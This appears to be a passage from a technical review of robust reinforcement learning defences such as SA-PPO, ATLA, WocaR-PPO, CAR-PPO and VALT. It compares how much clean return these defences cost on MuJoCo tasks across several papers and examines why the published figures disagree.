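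R(θ) = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where μ is the mean action and C is the covariance of the exploration noise. In effect it measures how far the mean action moves, in units of the agent's own noise. If a joint's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the worst allowed observation moves its mean force by 0.1, the term is ½ × (0.1/0.5)² = 0.02. A shift of 0.2 costs four times as much.

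SA-DQN's hinge loss has no further effect once the best action's value exceeds the others by a set margin. The PPO version has no such cut-off and penalizes every change in the mean action, including changes that would not reduce the agent's return and quick reactions that it needs. This is one reason to expect larger losses of unperturbed return in MuJoCo than in Atari.

The regulariser's gradient is zero at ŝ = s, so a plain gradient search for the worst ŝ would never leave that point. One solver, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), avoids this by adding random noise to each step. The other uses convex relaxation, as in SA-DQN. ε rises from zero to its target over the first three quarters of training.

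The comparison with undefended PPO is fairer than most of the Atari comparisons. Both agents trained for 2 million steps on Hopper and Walker2d and 10 million on Humanoid, using settings chosen for plain PPO. However, Zhang's group also tried up to six weights for the regulariser. The SGLD agent was much more robust on Humanoid, where the strongest of five attacks reduced its return only to 6074, compared with 884 for the undefended agent.

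### ATLA

SA-PPO makes the network smoother, but a smooth policy can still follow a route on which one small mistake is fatal. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains the agent against an opponent that plans ahead. The adversary is a second PPO agent. It sees the true state, outputs a change to the observation, which the software clips to ε, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Training then alternates between two steps:

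1. Hold the adversary fixed, collect a batch of attacked episodes and update the agent.
2. Hold the agent fixed, collect another batch and update the adversary.

When an agent faces a fixed adversary, the current observation no longer identifies the state, so memory helps. Zhang's group illustrates this with a small grid containing a target and some traps, in which the adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Under attack, the best memoryless policy for the clean grid repeatedly walks into a trap, while a controller with eight memory states scores almost as well as it would without an attack. The group therefore also trained ATLA agents with recurrent networks, and combined some of these with the SA-PPO regulariser.

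In ATLA, the agent collects all its training data under attack, so it is not trained to maximise clean return. It does well in clean episodes only to the extent that the behaviour it learns under attack also works there.

The next table gives clean returns from the 2021 paper, with penalties against the undefended feedforward agent.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
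| Undefended PPO, feedforward | 3167 | 4472 | 5687 | 7117 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 (−17.0%) | 4487 (−0.3%) | 4292 (24.5%) | 3632 (49.0%) |
| Critic-attack training | 2755 (13.0%) | 4058 (9.3%) | 3469 (39.0%) | 5241 (26.4%) |
| ATLA, feedforward | 2559 (19.2%) | 3138 (29.8%) | 4894 (13.9%) | 5417 (23.9%) |
| Undefended PPO, recurrent | 3060 (3.4%) | 2785 (37.7%) | 5696 (−0.2%) | 5609 (21.2%) |
| ATLA, recurrent | 3487 (−10.1%) | 3920 (12.3%) | 5612 (1.3%) | 5766 (19.0%) |
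| ATLA, recurrent, with regulariser | 3291 (−3.9%) | 3842 (14.1%) | 5359 (5.8%) | 6157 (13.5%) |

The same agents had these returns under the most damaging of six kinds of attack:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO, feedforward | 636 | 1086 | −872 | −660 |
| SA-PPO | 1076 | 2908 | 2511 | 3028 |
| Critic-attack training | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
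| ATLA, feedforward | 976 | 2213 | 33 | 2170 |
| Undefended PPO, recurrent | 784 | 1259 | −513 | −886 |
| ATLA, recurrent | 1224 | 3219 | 716 | 2485 |
| ATLA, recurrent, with regulariser | 1772 | 3239 | 3765 | 4806 |

The defended agents lost clean return in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the median penalty was 13.7%, compared with about half a percent in the Atari comparison. Three of the four gains were on Hopper. Short training can't explain the losses, because the ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps on three of the tasks, where the baseline trained for 2 million, and both trained for 10 million on Ant.

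A larger loss of unperturbed return did not bring more robustness. On HalfCheetah, the agent that lost the least, 13.5%, was also the most robust. Critic-attack training lowered unperturbed return by between 9% and 39% in every task and left the agents about as easy to defeat as undefended ones.

SA-PPO's 49.0% loss on HalfCheetah is the largest in the table and one of the most reliable figures. The agent scored between 3589 and 3632 with no attack and under three of the weaker attacks, so the clean score is not a fluke. Zhang's group chose the regulariser's weight to maximise worst-case return, regardless of clean return, so 49.0% is the loss at the most robust setting they found.

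Some of the other SA-PPO figures are harder to trust. On Ant, the agent averaged 4292 without an attack but 4986 under random noise, a difference of about eight standard errors. If 4986 is closer to what the agent can do, the penalty is 12.3%, not 24.5%. On Hopper, the clean returns and standard deviations of both the undefended agent and SA-PPO are nearly identical to those in the 2020 paper, yet SA-PPO's return under random noise of the same size fell from 3709 in that paper to 2710 in the later one. The most likely explanation is that the group reused the old clean figures and ran the attacks on newly trained agents. The 17.0% gain would then repeat the 2020 result rather than independently confirm it.

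Zhang's group trained 21 agents per method, ranked them by attacked return, and took all these figures from the median agent. That guards against picking a agent that was robust by luck, but the selected agent's clean return can be well above or below the median clean return.

### Why critic-attack training collapsed in one paper and not in the other

The same defence gave very different results in the two papers. On Hopper, PPO trained under the critic attack scored 174 in the 2020 paper and 2755 in the 2021 paper. On Walker2d, it scored −11 and 4058. The research group was largely the same, and so were the perturbation budgets and the basic PPO settings for these two tasks.

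Neither paper explains the difference. The 2021 paper doesn't give the share of steps attacked, so it may have been smaller. The agent it reports was also the median of 21, whereas the 2020 paper describes repeated training only for undefended PPO and SA-PPO. Bad luck in a single run is still an unlikely cause, because all six attacked PPO agents in the 2020 paper failed, across three tasks and two shares of attacked steps.

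Another possible explanation is that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn. But this attack barely affected a fully trained Walker2d agent, so the explanation holds only if the attack is far more harmful early in training.

The PPO collapse and DDPG's survival may have a more mundane cause, which is that the software recorded the wrong observations. Zhang and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that the agent must learn from the altered observations it acted on, and that training on the true states instead gives worse results. PPO's update depends on how likely the old policy was to choose each recorded action. If the software records the true state beside an action that the agent chose after seeing an altered observation, that probability is wrong and the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction. DDPG would suffer less, because it can learn from an action no matter why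 the agent took it. This explanation is a guess, because the 2020 paper doesn't say which observations the software recorded.

The milder 2021 results also have a flaw. For critic-attack training on Walker2d and Ant, the paper reports the same mean and standard deviation for clean episodes as for episodes under the critic attack, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The resulting error is likely small, since the two returns differ by 74 points on Hopper and 199 on HalfCheetah. Even if 4058 is an attacked return, the agent that earned it can walk. The 2021 penalties of 9% to 39% are therefore a better guide to how much unperturbed return this defence loses than the 2020 collapse, which is more informative about how easily the training goes wrong.

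### PA-ATLA and WocaR-PPO

ATLA's adversary has to learn a change for every sensor reading, which is hard on Ant because it has 111 readings. In 2022, Yanchao Sun and colleagues divided this task into two steps in their version, PA-ATLA. The adversary learns only the direction in which to push the agent's action, which takes eight numbers on Ant. A gradient calculation then finds the allowed observation that pushes the action that way.

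WocaR-PPO works like the DQN version, except that the actions an adversary could induce form a continuous range. Liang and colleagues use convex relaxation to compute the lowest and highest force at each joint, then use gradient descent to search that range for the action with the lowest worst-case value.

Robust training can change how an agent moves. Liang and colleagues describe a PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d that hops on one leg, a habit they suspect suits one particular attacker, while their own agent walks with its body lowered. Such a cautious gait could well be slower without an attack, but they present it as evidence about robustness, not clean return.

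### Off-policy defences

PPO is no longer the strongest ordinary agent on these tasks. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience, as DDPG does, and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. In 2025, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* introduced a defence for it called virtual alternative training (VALT). The adversary's value for any situation is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so one Q-function can serve both sides and the adversary needs no episodes of its own. VALT comes in two versions:

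- VALT-EPS trains the agent on a mixture of random changes and the worst change that a short gradient search can find.
- VALT-SOFT trains a network to generate the changes, with more damaging ones more likely.

The paper compares these agents with PPO agents that its researchers retrained from published code. The table lists clean returns and the penalties relative to undefended PPO in the upper half and undefended SAC in the lower half.

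| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO | 3018 | 3895 | 5628 | 5917 |
| PPO with SA regulariser | 3617 (−19.8%) | 4323 (−11.0%) | 5543 (1.5%) | 5613 (5.1%) |
| ATLA-PPO | 3484 (−15.4%) | 3948 (−1.4%) | 5433 (3.5%) | 5082 (14.1%) |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 2522 (16.4%) | 3370 (13.5%) | 5350 (4.9%) | 5137 (13.2%) |
| WocaR-PPO | 3689 (−22.2%) | 4579 (−17.6%) | 5501 (2.3%) | 4388 (25.8%) |
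| Undefended SAC | 3199 | 5866 | 6583 | 10,985 |
| SAC with SA regulariser | 3237 (−1.2%) | 5840 (0.4%) | 6790 (−3.1%) | 6350 (42.2%) |
| SAC against a PPO adversary | 3359 (−5.0%) | 3493 (40.5%) | 6351 (3.5%) | 7487 (31.8%) |
| VALT-EPS | 3297 (−3.1%) | 5901 (−0.6%) | 6332 (3.8%) | 6027 (45.1%) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3228 (−0.9%) | 5604 (4.5%) | 6719 (−2.1%) | 5881 (46.5%) |

Each figure is an average over 20 episodes of the median agent from eight training runs. On Ant, undefended SAC's return varies so much between episodes that its average has a standard error of about 410 points, which is larger than its difference from any defended SAC agent. The Ant column therefore doesn't show clearly whether the defences raise or lower SAC's return. WocaR-PPO's 25.8% loss on HalfCheetah may be partly due to shorter training, since it trained for 2 million steps there and undefended PPO trained for 5 million.

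Defended agents lose the most unperturbed return on HalfCheetah. Undefended SAC earns almost twice the return of undefended PPO there, and every defended agent earns 32% to 47% less than undefended SAC. Training length doesn't explain VALT's loss, because VALT and undefended SAC both trained for one million steps. Measured against undefended PPO, the VALT-EPS agent would show a gain of 1.9%.

The extra speed seems to depend on exact sensor readings. Random noise within the budget cut undefended SAC's return on HalfCheetah from 10,985 to 6411, while VALT-EPS scored 5900 under the same noise. The lowest return for VALT-EPS under any of the attacks was 4647, compared with −51 for undefended SAC. The defended agents give up the extra speed for robustness, which looks like a real trade-off and not just poor training. The researchers say they could find no regulariser weight for SAC on HalfCheetah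 that avoided it.

Part of VALT-EPS's penalty comes from the SA regulariser, which it also uses on HalfCheetah. Without the regulariser, its clean return rose to 7313, still a penalty of 33.4%, but its worst attacked return fell from 4647 to 2416.

An attempt to apply WocaR to SAC failed on all four tasks. The agents learned well at first but got worse as ε rose. The researchers suspect that the policy was never trained against the attacks its worst-case critic predicted.

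### Why some defended agents score higher

Restricting a policy ought to lower its clean return if the policy is already optimal, but trained policies rarely are. An agent sees only a small fraction of the possible observations during training, particularly on Humanoid, where each observation has 376 readings. The regulariser makes the network output similar actions for observations close to those the agent has seen, so what it learns in one posture carries over to similar ones. Zhang and colleagues note that comparable terms are used to reduce overfitting elsewhere in machine learning, though they did not test this explanation for their own gains.

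Smoother reactions may also mean fewer falls. On Hopper, the standard deviation of return across clean episodes fell from 542 for undefended PPO to 2 for SA-PPO with the convex solver, so the defended agent hardly ever had a bad episode. On HalfCheetah, a fall doesn't end the episode, so the agent gains less from steadiness, and the regulariser greatly reduced clean return.

Fewer falls can't account for all of the Humanoid gain. The undefended agent averaged 5271 in clean episodes, with a standard deviation of 1074, and 5648 under random noise, with a standard deviation of 87. It would therefore probably average about 5650 in clean episodes without falls. Removing every fall would add about 380 points, but the SGLD agent averaged 1353 points more than the undefended agent.

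The rival explanation is that the baseline was weak. SA-DDPG, which is DDPG with the equivalent regulariser, penalises the distance between the actions chosen on s and ŝ. With the convex solver it scored 4540 on Walker2d, 143% more than undefended DDPG's 1870. But undefended PPO scored 4620 on the same task in the same paper, so the regulariser improved a poorly performing algorithm without raising clean return above what PPO already achieved. On Ant, SA-DDPG scored 2254 and DDPG 1487, while undefended PPO scored 5687 in the 2021 paper. On Hopper, where DDPG was already competitive at 3302, SA-DDPG lost between 5% and 7%.

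The 2025 results follow the same pattern. Undefended PPO's return on Hopper varied widely (3018 ± 879), and three of the four PPO defences beat it by 15% to 22%. Undefended SAC's return barely varied (3199 ± 1), and no SAC defence beat it by more than 5%. On Walker2d, the largest gain was 17.6% over undefended PPO and 0.6% over undefended SAC. On Hopper, SAC trained for a tenth as many steps as PPO and finished below the best defended PPO agents, so it is not simply the better baseline there.

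The two explanations overlap, because a regulariser that steadies training will help most where training is unsteady. They differ over whether the gain should survive when the baseline is improved by other means. It should if the regulariser adds something of its own, and on Humanoid the gain did survive. Zhang's group had already more than doubled the baseline's return by retuning its learning rates, and SA-PPO still had a higher return across at least 15 training runs of each method. This is the best evidence in these papers that robust training can raise clean return, but it comes from only one task, and the group did not try steadying the undefended agent by other means, such as a regulariser unrelated to the adversary.

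## The same defences measured in different papers

In the 2021 ATLA paper, SA-PPO loses 49.0% of its clean return on HalfCheetah. Two other groups later trained SA-PPO on the same task and measured losses of about 5%. It is therefore unclear how much of a published penalty is due to the defence and how much to who trained it.

In 2025, Li and colleagues retrained three earlier defences, SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, alongside their new one, CAR-PPO. They used each method's official code with some parameters adjusted, trained 17 agents per method and reported the agent with middling performance. All agents used simple feedforward networks. SA-PPO, WocaR-PPO and CAR-PPO trained for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 10 million on Ant. RADIAL-PPO trained for 4 million steps on the first three tasks, as in its official code.

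### CAR-PPO's loss

In PPO's clipped update, x is the ratio of a recorded action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The advantage A is positive if the action did better than expected, and η sets how far x can usefully move from 1:

g(x, A) = min{ x·A, clip(x, 1 − η, 1 + η)·A }

CAR-PPO computes the new policy's probability on the worst observation the adversary may show. The loss for recorded step i is

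ℓᵢ = −H(sᵢ)/β − min over ŝ ∈ B(sᵢ) of g( π(aᵢ|ŝ) / π_old(aᵢ|sᵢ), Aᵢ )

H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. The loss includes a reward for entropy, scaled by β, to keep the agent exploring. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2, η is 0.2, and the ratio is 1.1 on the true observation but 0.75 on the worst altered one. This step would count as 2.2 in ordinary PPO but 1.5 in CAR-PPO. Training with CAR-PPO then makes the good action more likely on the altered observation too.

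The total loss is an average of the per-step losses ℓᵢ, weighted by exp(ℓᵢ/λ). A small λ concentrates training on the steps with the highest loss, and a large λ weights all steps almost equally, as in CAR-DQN. Li's group adds this loss to the ordinary PPO loss and finds the worst observation with either PGD or SGLD.

CAR-PPO should lose less clean return than SA-PPO, because it penalises only changes that make good actions less likely or bad ones more likely, while SA-PPO penalises every change in the mean action.

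RADIAL-PPO, from Oikarinen and colleagues, uses a very similar training loss. It also puts worst-case action probabilities into PPO's formula, using the lowest possible probability for good actions and the highest for bad ones. It computes these probabilities from interval bounds, which are loose, and weights all steps equally.

### Clean returns in the 2025 retraining

The table gives the clean returns, with the penalty relative to undefended PPO in brackets.

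| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO | 3081 | 4622 | 5048 | 5381 |
| SA-PPO | 3518 (−14.2%) | 4875 (−5.5%) | 4780 (5.3%) | 5367 (0.3%) |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3254 (−5.6%) | 2531 (45.2%) | 4739 (6.1%) | 4358 (19.0%) |
| WocaR-PPO | 3629 (−17.8%) | 4226 (8.6%) | 4723 (6.4%) | 4069 (24.4%) |
| CAR-PPO, SGLD | 3566 (−15.7%) | 4622 (0%) | 4599 (8.9%) | 5056 (6.0%) |
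| CAR-PPO, PGD | 3711 (−20.4%) | 4755 (−2.9%) | 5053 (−0.1%) | 5029 (6.5%) |

Another experiment in the same paper suggests how large a difference in clean return has to be to be meaningful. Li and colleagues trained PPO with a loss that emphasises large errors more than ordinary PPO does, but less than CAR-PPO. These agents were almost as easy to defeat as undefended ones, and their worst attacked return on HalfCheetah was −192. Yet their clean return was 13% above the baseline on Hopper and 13% below it on HalfCheetah, which are larger changes than most of the defences produced on those two tasks.

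### Why SA-PPO's penalty shrank

On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's penalty fell from 49.0% to 5.3% because the undefended agent's return dropped from 7117 to 5048 and SA-PPO's return rose from 3632 to 4780. The gap between them narrowed by 3217 points, of which 2069, or nearly two thirds, came from the weaker baseline. The penalty would have been 28.1% if only the baseline had changed and 32.8% if only SA-PPO's return had changed.

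On Ant, the penalty fell from 24.5% to 0.3%, mostly because the defended agent improved. SA-PPO gained 1075 points, while the baseline lost only 306, falling from 5687 to 5381. The earlier penalty was already doubtful, because that SA-PPO agent had scored higher under random noise than without it.

SA-PPO's higher clean return on HalfCheetah came with a loss of robustness. Under the learned adversary that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, their agent scored 3028, but the 2025 agent scored only 1443. Zhang's group had tuned the regulariser's weight for robustness alone, and a smaller weight in the later work would explain both the higher clean return and the weaker defence. The 49.0% and the 5.3% would then describe two settings of SA-PPO, one much more strongly regularised than the other.

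That explanation doesn't work for Ant. The 2025 agent scored higher there than the older agent, both without an attack and under the learned adversary (4227 versus 2511). Either the older agent had trained badly or the later adversary was weaker.

### Four papers side by side

Two more groups have retrained some of these defences. In 2024, Sun and colleagues trained 15 agents per method on Hopper and Walker2d to compare them with S-PPO, a smoothed version of PPO. The 2025 VALT paper covers all four tasks. The next table labels each paper by the method it introduced and shows clean returns, with penalties relative to each paper's own undefended PPO agent.

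| Agent and task | ATLA, 2021 | S-PPO, 2024 | CAR-PPO, 2025 | VALT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO, Hopper | 3167 | 3321 | 3081 | 3018 |
| Undefended PPO, Walker2d | 4472 | 4301 | 4622 | 3895 |
| Undefended PPO, Ant | 5687 | 6141 | 5381 | 5628 |
| Undefended PPO, HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5371 | 5048 | 5917 |
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 3705 (−17.0%) | 2772 (16.5%) | 3518 (−14.2%) | 3617 (−19.8%) |
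| SA-PPO, Walker2d | 4487 (−0.3%) | 4329 (−0.7%) | 4875 (−5.5%) | 4323 (−11.0%) |
| SA-PPO, Ant | 4292 (24.5%) | – | 5367 (0.3%) | 5543 (1.5%) |
| SA-PPO, HalfCheetah | 3632 (49.0%) | – | 4780 (5.3%) | 5613 (5.1%) |
| WocaR-PPO, Hopper | – | 3652 (−10.0%) | 3629 (−17.8%) | 3689 (−22.2%) |
| WocaR-PPO, Walker2d | – | 4110 (4.4%) | 4226 (8.6%) | 4579 (−17.6%) |
| WocaR-PPO, Ant | – | – | 4069 (24.4%) | 5501 (2.3%) |
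| WocaR-PPO, HalfCheetah | – | – | 4723 (6.4%) | 4388 (25.8%) |
| RADIAL-PPO, Hopper | – | 3291 (0.9%) | 3254 (−5.6%) | – |
| RADIAL-PPO, Walker2d | – | 2221 (48.4%) | 2531 (45.2%) | – |
| PA-ATLA, Hopper | – | 3508 (−5.6%) | – | 2522 (16.4%) |
| PA-ATLA, Walker2d | – | 2548 (40.8%) | – | 3370 (13.5%) |

Across the twelve combinations of defence and task, the highest and lowest penalties measured for the same combination typically differ by 22 percentage points, which is more than the median penalty in the ATLA paper (13.7%). In four of the twelve, the defence lowers clean return in one paper but not in another.

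One group found that WocaR-PPO lost about a quarter of its return on Ant and little on HalfCheetah, and the other group found the reverse. Together, the two papers suggest that about one training effort in several goes badly, regardless of the task. Either paper alone might give the impression that WocaR has trouble with a particular kind of body.

A few results are consistent across papers. SA-PPO never lost clean return on Walker2d, WocaR-PPO gained clean return on Hopper in all three papers that tested it, and RADIAL-PPO lost nearly half its clean return on Walker2d both times it was tested there.

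ATLA also did better when another group trained it. With feedforward networks, Zhang's group had found penalties of 19.2% on Hopper and 29.8% on Walker2d, while Sun and colleagues found a gain of 7.7% on Hopper and a penalty of 17.1% on Walker2d. Sun and colleagues' PA-ATLA results are less comparable with the original method, because they deliberately left out the SA-PPO regulariser that the original developers had combined with it.

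Baselines differ most on HalfCheetah, where the highest undefended return, 7117, is 41% above the lowest. On the other three tasks, the gap is 10% to 19%. It isn't clear why no other paper came close to the 7117 from Zhang's group. The group searched for good learning rates and exploration settings on HalfCheetah, so its baseline may be the best tuned. Differences in software could also contribute. Longer training probably isn't the reason, because the group's agent trained for only 2 million steps, while the VALT paper's PPO agent trained for 5 million and reached 5917.

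How the groups chose which agent to report adds more uncertainty. Zhang's group picked its median agent by attacked return, so that agent's clean return could be as variable as a single training run's. If clean return varied between runs with a standard deviation of 500 points, the median clean return of 17 agents would have a standard deviation of about 150 points, but the clean return of an agent chosen on other grounds would still have one of 500. The difference in clean return between two such agents would have a standard deviation of about 700 points, or 14% of the 2025 HalfCheetah baseline. Sun's group partly avoided this problem by including clean return among its selection criteria.

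### Did the competing methods get a fair chance?

Researchers who propose a defence have more reason to tune it well than to tune its competitors. This can affect comparisons even when the researchers are honest, because they know their own method better and spend more time on it.

CAR-PPO's own results show how much tuning can matter. Li and colleagues tried three values of λ on each task with each solver. These are the clean returns with PGD:

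| λ | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3247 (29.7%) | 4751 (5.9%) |
| 100 | 4755 (−2.9%) | 3291 (34.8%) |
| 1000 | 3400 (26.4%) | 5053 (−0.1%) |

The middle value of λ did best on Walker2d and worst on HalfCheetah, so some of the variation is probably luck in training rather than an effect of λ. Trying several values helps either way, since it gives a method more chances to produce a good agent. A group that took CAR-PPO from this paper and used the best Walker2d setting for every task could have published a HalfCheetah penalty of 35%, similar to the large penalties for RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO. In seven of the eight combinations of task and solver, the main results use the λ with the best worst-case return. The paper gives much less detail about how the other methods were tuned.

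Poor tuning may not explain even RADIAL-PPO's 45.2% penalty on Walker2d, where it seems most likely because CAR-PPO has such a similar loss and shows a small gain. Sun and colleagues found almost the same penalty a year earlier, and one of them, Tsui-Wei Weng, had co-written the RADIAL paper. They had a newer method to promote, but they also had good reason to make RADIAL's loss work, because they used it to train a version of S-PPO. That version scored only 2117 on Walker2d. RADIAL-PPO also had twice as many training steps as CAR-PPO in the 2025 comparison.

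The two results aren't fully independent. Li's group thanks Chung-En Sun, first author on the S-PPO paper, for help with the experimental setup, so a bad RADIAL setting could have passed from one project to the other. Still, it now seems more likely that RADIAL-PPO really does perform badly on Walker2d at the settings researchers have been using. Its loose interval bounds are a plausible cause, but neither group tested this by replacing the bounds with a gradient search and changing nothing else.

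The case against WocaR-PPO on Ant is weaker. Li's group also had help from Yongyuan Liang, WocaR's first author, so they are less likely to have simply neglected the method. But the WocaR-PPO agent in the VALT paper lost only 2.3% on the same task, so the 24.4% loss can't be a fixed property of the method.

### CAR-PPO against stronger baselines

CAR-PPO's return of 5053 on HalfCheetah is 5 points above the baseline in its own paper, which is the lowest of the four baselines. Against the other three, the same return would be a penalty of 5.9%, 14.6% or 29.0%, assuming that the groups set up the task in the same way. CAR-PPO can therefore match the undefended agent that this group trained, but this doesn't show that robustness came without a loss of return, because other groups' undefended agents had higher returns.

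An older defence may have a better combination of clean and attacked return than CAR-PPO. On HalfCheetah, the recurrent ATLA agent with the SA-PPO regulariser scored 6157 without an attack and 4806 under the worst attack that Zhang and colleagues tried. CAR-PPO scored 5053 and 4860. Li's group didn't include ATLA in its comparison. The comparison here isn't exact, because the ATLA agent trained for 5 million steps and was never tested against PA-AD, a strong attack used on CAR-PPO.

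The loss on Ant is smaller but more convincing. All six CAR-PPO settings that Li's group lists for Ant scored below the undefended agent, by 1.8% to 8.9%. All six are compared with the same undefended agent, so a lucky score for that agent could exaggerate every loss. But its return of 5381 is the lowest Ant baseline in the four papers, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Li's group proved that robustness need not lower clean return, but the proof applies only to a perfect policy, so it doesn't contradict these losses.

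### Another gain on Humanoid

SA-PPO's 26% gain on Humanoid was the best evidence that robust training can raise clean return, but it came from a single research group. Sun and colleagues found a larger gain with a different defence, S-PPO, which applies randomised smoothing during training as well as afterwards and uses the median of the actions the network outputs. S-PPO scored 6956 on Humanoid, compared with 4913 for the undefended agent, a gain of 42%. The gain is still 32% against the higher baseline of 5271 in Zhang's 2020 paper.

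S-PPO's results on the other tasks are more ordinary. It gained 7.9% on Hopper and 5.8% on Walker2d, and lost 4.3% on HalfCheetah and 7.9% on Ant.

The SA-PPO experiments left open whether the gain depends on training against the worst observation or would come from anything that steadies training. The Humanoid result helps answer this. The basic version of S-PPO trains with random noise and no adversary, yet it gains at least as much. It was still easy to defeat, since the PA-AD attack reduced its return to 265. Much of the gain on Humanoid therefore probably comes from smoother training, which does not require adversarial training.

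## How the penalty varies with budget, training settings and environment

Research groups have measured quite different penalties for the same defence on the same task, so comparing papers reveals little about the effect of any single training choice. Experiments that change one setting and keep the rest fixed are more useful, but few exist, and most cover a handful of tasks.

### Training budget and testing budget

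The training budget limits the adversary that the agent learns against, and the testing budget limits the adversary that attacks the trained agent. Only the training budget can affect clean return, because the agent's network is fixed during testing.

The training budget is easy to confuse with the test budget because results tables often print clean return beside attacked returns at several budgets. Oikarinen and colleagues trained all their robust Atari agents at ε = 1/255 but tested them at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. Their RADIAL agent for BankHeist had a clean return of 1349.5, 1.8% higher than the ordinary DQN. When Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) attacked RADIAL in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, it scored 581.5 at 5/255 and 0 at 10/255. The 1.8% gain came from training at 1/255, and an agent trained to withstand 10/255 might have a much lower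 clean return.

### The share of steps attacked

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG agents with the critic-based attack applied during none, half or all of the training steps. The table shows the agents' clean returns, with penalties in brackets.

| Share of steps attacked | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3302 | 1870 | 1487 |
| 50% | 2694 (18.4%) | 1818 (2.8%) | 1522 (−2.4%) |
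| 100% | 973 (70.5%) | 462 (75.3%) | 1082 (27.2%) |

The loss doesn't grow in proportion to the share of steps attacked. On Walker2d and Ant, attacking half the steps changed clean return by less than one standard error, while attacking all of them had a large effect on all three tasks. The figures come from the median agent of 11 training runs, ranked by return under attack, so an unlucky run could explain the 27% loss on Ant but is less likely to explain losses of 70% or more.

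An agent attacked on half its training steps acts on true observations the rest of the time, so it gets practice at the clean task that an agent attacked on every step does not. On Walker2d, the agent attacked on every step scored 809 under the critic attack it had trained against but only 462 in clean episodes, a difference of about three standard errors.

Hopper doesn't fit that explanation, because the always-attacked agent scored 973 in clean episodes and 62 under the critic attack. Its clean return hardly varied between episodes. Hopper agents get one point per step for staying upright, and episodes last at most 1000 steps, so this agent had probably learned to stand almost still.

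The extra attacks didn't improve robustness either. As the share rose, return under the strongest attack fell from 606 to 41 and then to 24 on Hopper, and from 142 to 31 and then to −52 on Ant.

The share of attacked steps an agent can tolerate also depends on the algorithm and the adversary. PPO had already collapsed when half its steps were attacked. ATLA agents collect all their data under attack, but the recurrent version with a regulariser never lost more than about 14%. Full exposure may have done less damage because ATLA's adversary starts untrained and improves alongside the agent, so its early attacks are weak.

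### The weight of the regulariser

SA-PPO's regulariser has a weight, κ, that sets how much changes in the agent's action add to the training loss. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues varied κ on Hopper while keeping ε fixed. At 0.03, the value they chose, clean return was 3705, 17.0% above the baseline's 3167. At 1.0 it was 1436, a penalty of 54.7%.

When the weight κ is large enough, an agent can reduce its training loss most easily by barely reacting to any observation, and a one-legged body that barely reacts can't run well. The heavier weights didn't make SA-PPO as robust as the ATLA agents, so much of the drop in clean return was needless.

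The effect of the weight κ also depends on the budget ε. If the policy is roughly linear over small changes, doubling ε doubles the largest shift in the mean action. The regulariser squares that shift, so doubling ε has about the same effect as multiplying κ by four.

A stronger regulariser could account for much of the 49.0% loss on HalfCheetah in the 2021 paper. The settings table leaves κ blank for that task and lists 0.1 in the next column, for a setting that should be zero according to the text, so κ was probably 0.1. That is about three times the weight used on Hopper, and ε was twice as large, so for two equally sensitive policies the regulariser would be about 13 times as strong on HalfCheetah. The same calculation doesn't explain the loss on Ant. With κ at 0.003, the regulariser there would be less than half as strong as on Hopper, yet SA-PPO lost clean return on Ant and gained it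 on Hopper.

### Training length

The 2021 paper also tested ATLA agents at five points during training. The next table gives clean returns for the recurrent version with the regulariser, and its penalties relative to the fully trained undefended feedforward agent.

| Training completed | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3440 (−8.6%) | 989 (77.9%) | 2634 (53.7%) | 4525 (36.4%) |
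| 40% | 1161 (63.3%) | 3506 (21.6%) | 4532 (20.3%) | 5567 (21.8%) |
| 60% | 3013 (4.9%) | 2203 (50.7%) | 5007 (12.0%) | 5955 (16.3%) |
| 80% | 3569 (−12.7%) | 3803 (15.0%) | 5127 (9.8%) | 5956 (16.3%) |
| 100% | 3291 (−3.9%) | 3842 (14.1%) | 5393 (5.2%) | 6300 (11.5%) |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the penalty shrank through most of training and was still shrinking at the end. The undefended HalfCheetah agent trained for 2 million steps, which the defended agent reached 40% of the way through its training. If both had stopped at 2 million steps, the penalty would have been 21.8% instead of 11.5%. Part of the apparent loss in return from robustness is due to slower learning, and longer training can recover that part. Zhang's group also found that training with an adversary usually takes more steps to converge.

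Robustness improved over the same period. On Ant, return under one strong attack rose from 216 at the first checkpoint to 4136 at the last. There was no sign that the agent lost clean return as its return under attack improved.

Hopper and Walker2d were much less steady. The Hopper agent's return fell from 3440 to 1161, then rose to 3013. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes, so swings this large reflect changes in the agent, not chance in testing. On these two tasks, the measured penalty depends heavily on when training stops.

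### Why a strong adversary lowers clean return

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses a narrow bridge to illustrate the problem. On open ground, a wrong step does little harm and the agent can recover even from strong interference, but on the bridge a single wrong step can be fatal. The effect of a strong adversary on clean return depends on whether the agent has another route to its goal.

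Suppose an agent trained against an adversary learns to take a slightly longer route, which is sensible under attack. It still takes that route when there is no adversary, and the return it loses by doing so is a clean-return penalty.

If the bridge is the only route, a strong enough adversary can stop the agent from ever crossing during training. When every attempt fails, no action does better than another, so the agent has nothing to learn from. It may then be unable to cross even without the adversary.

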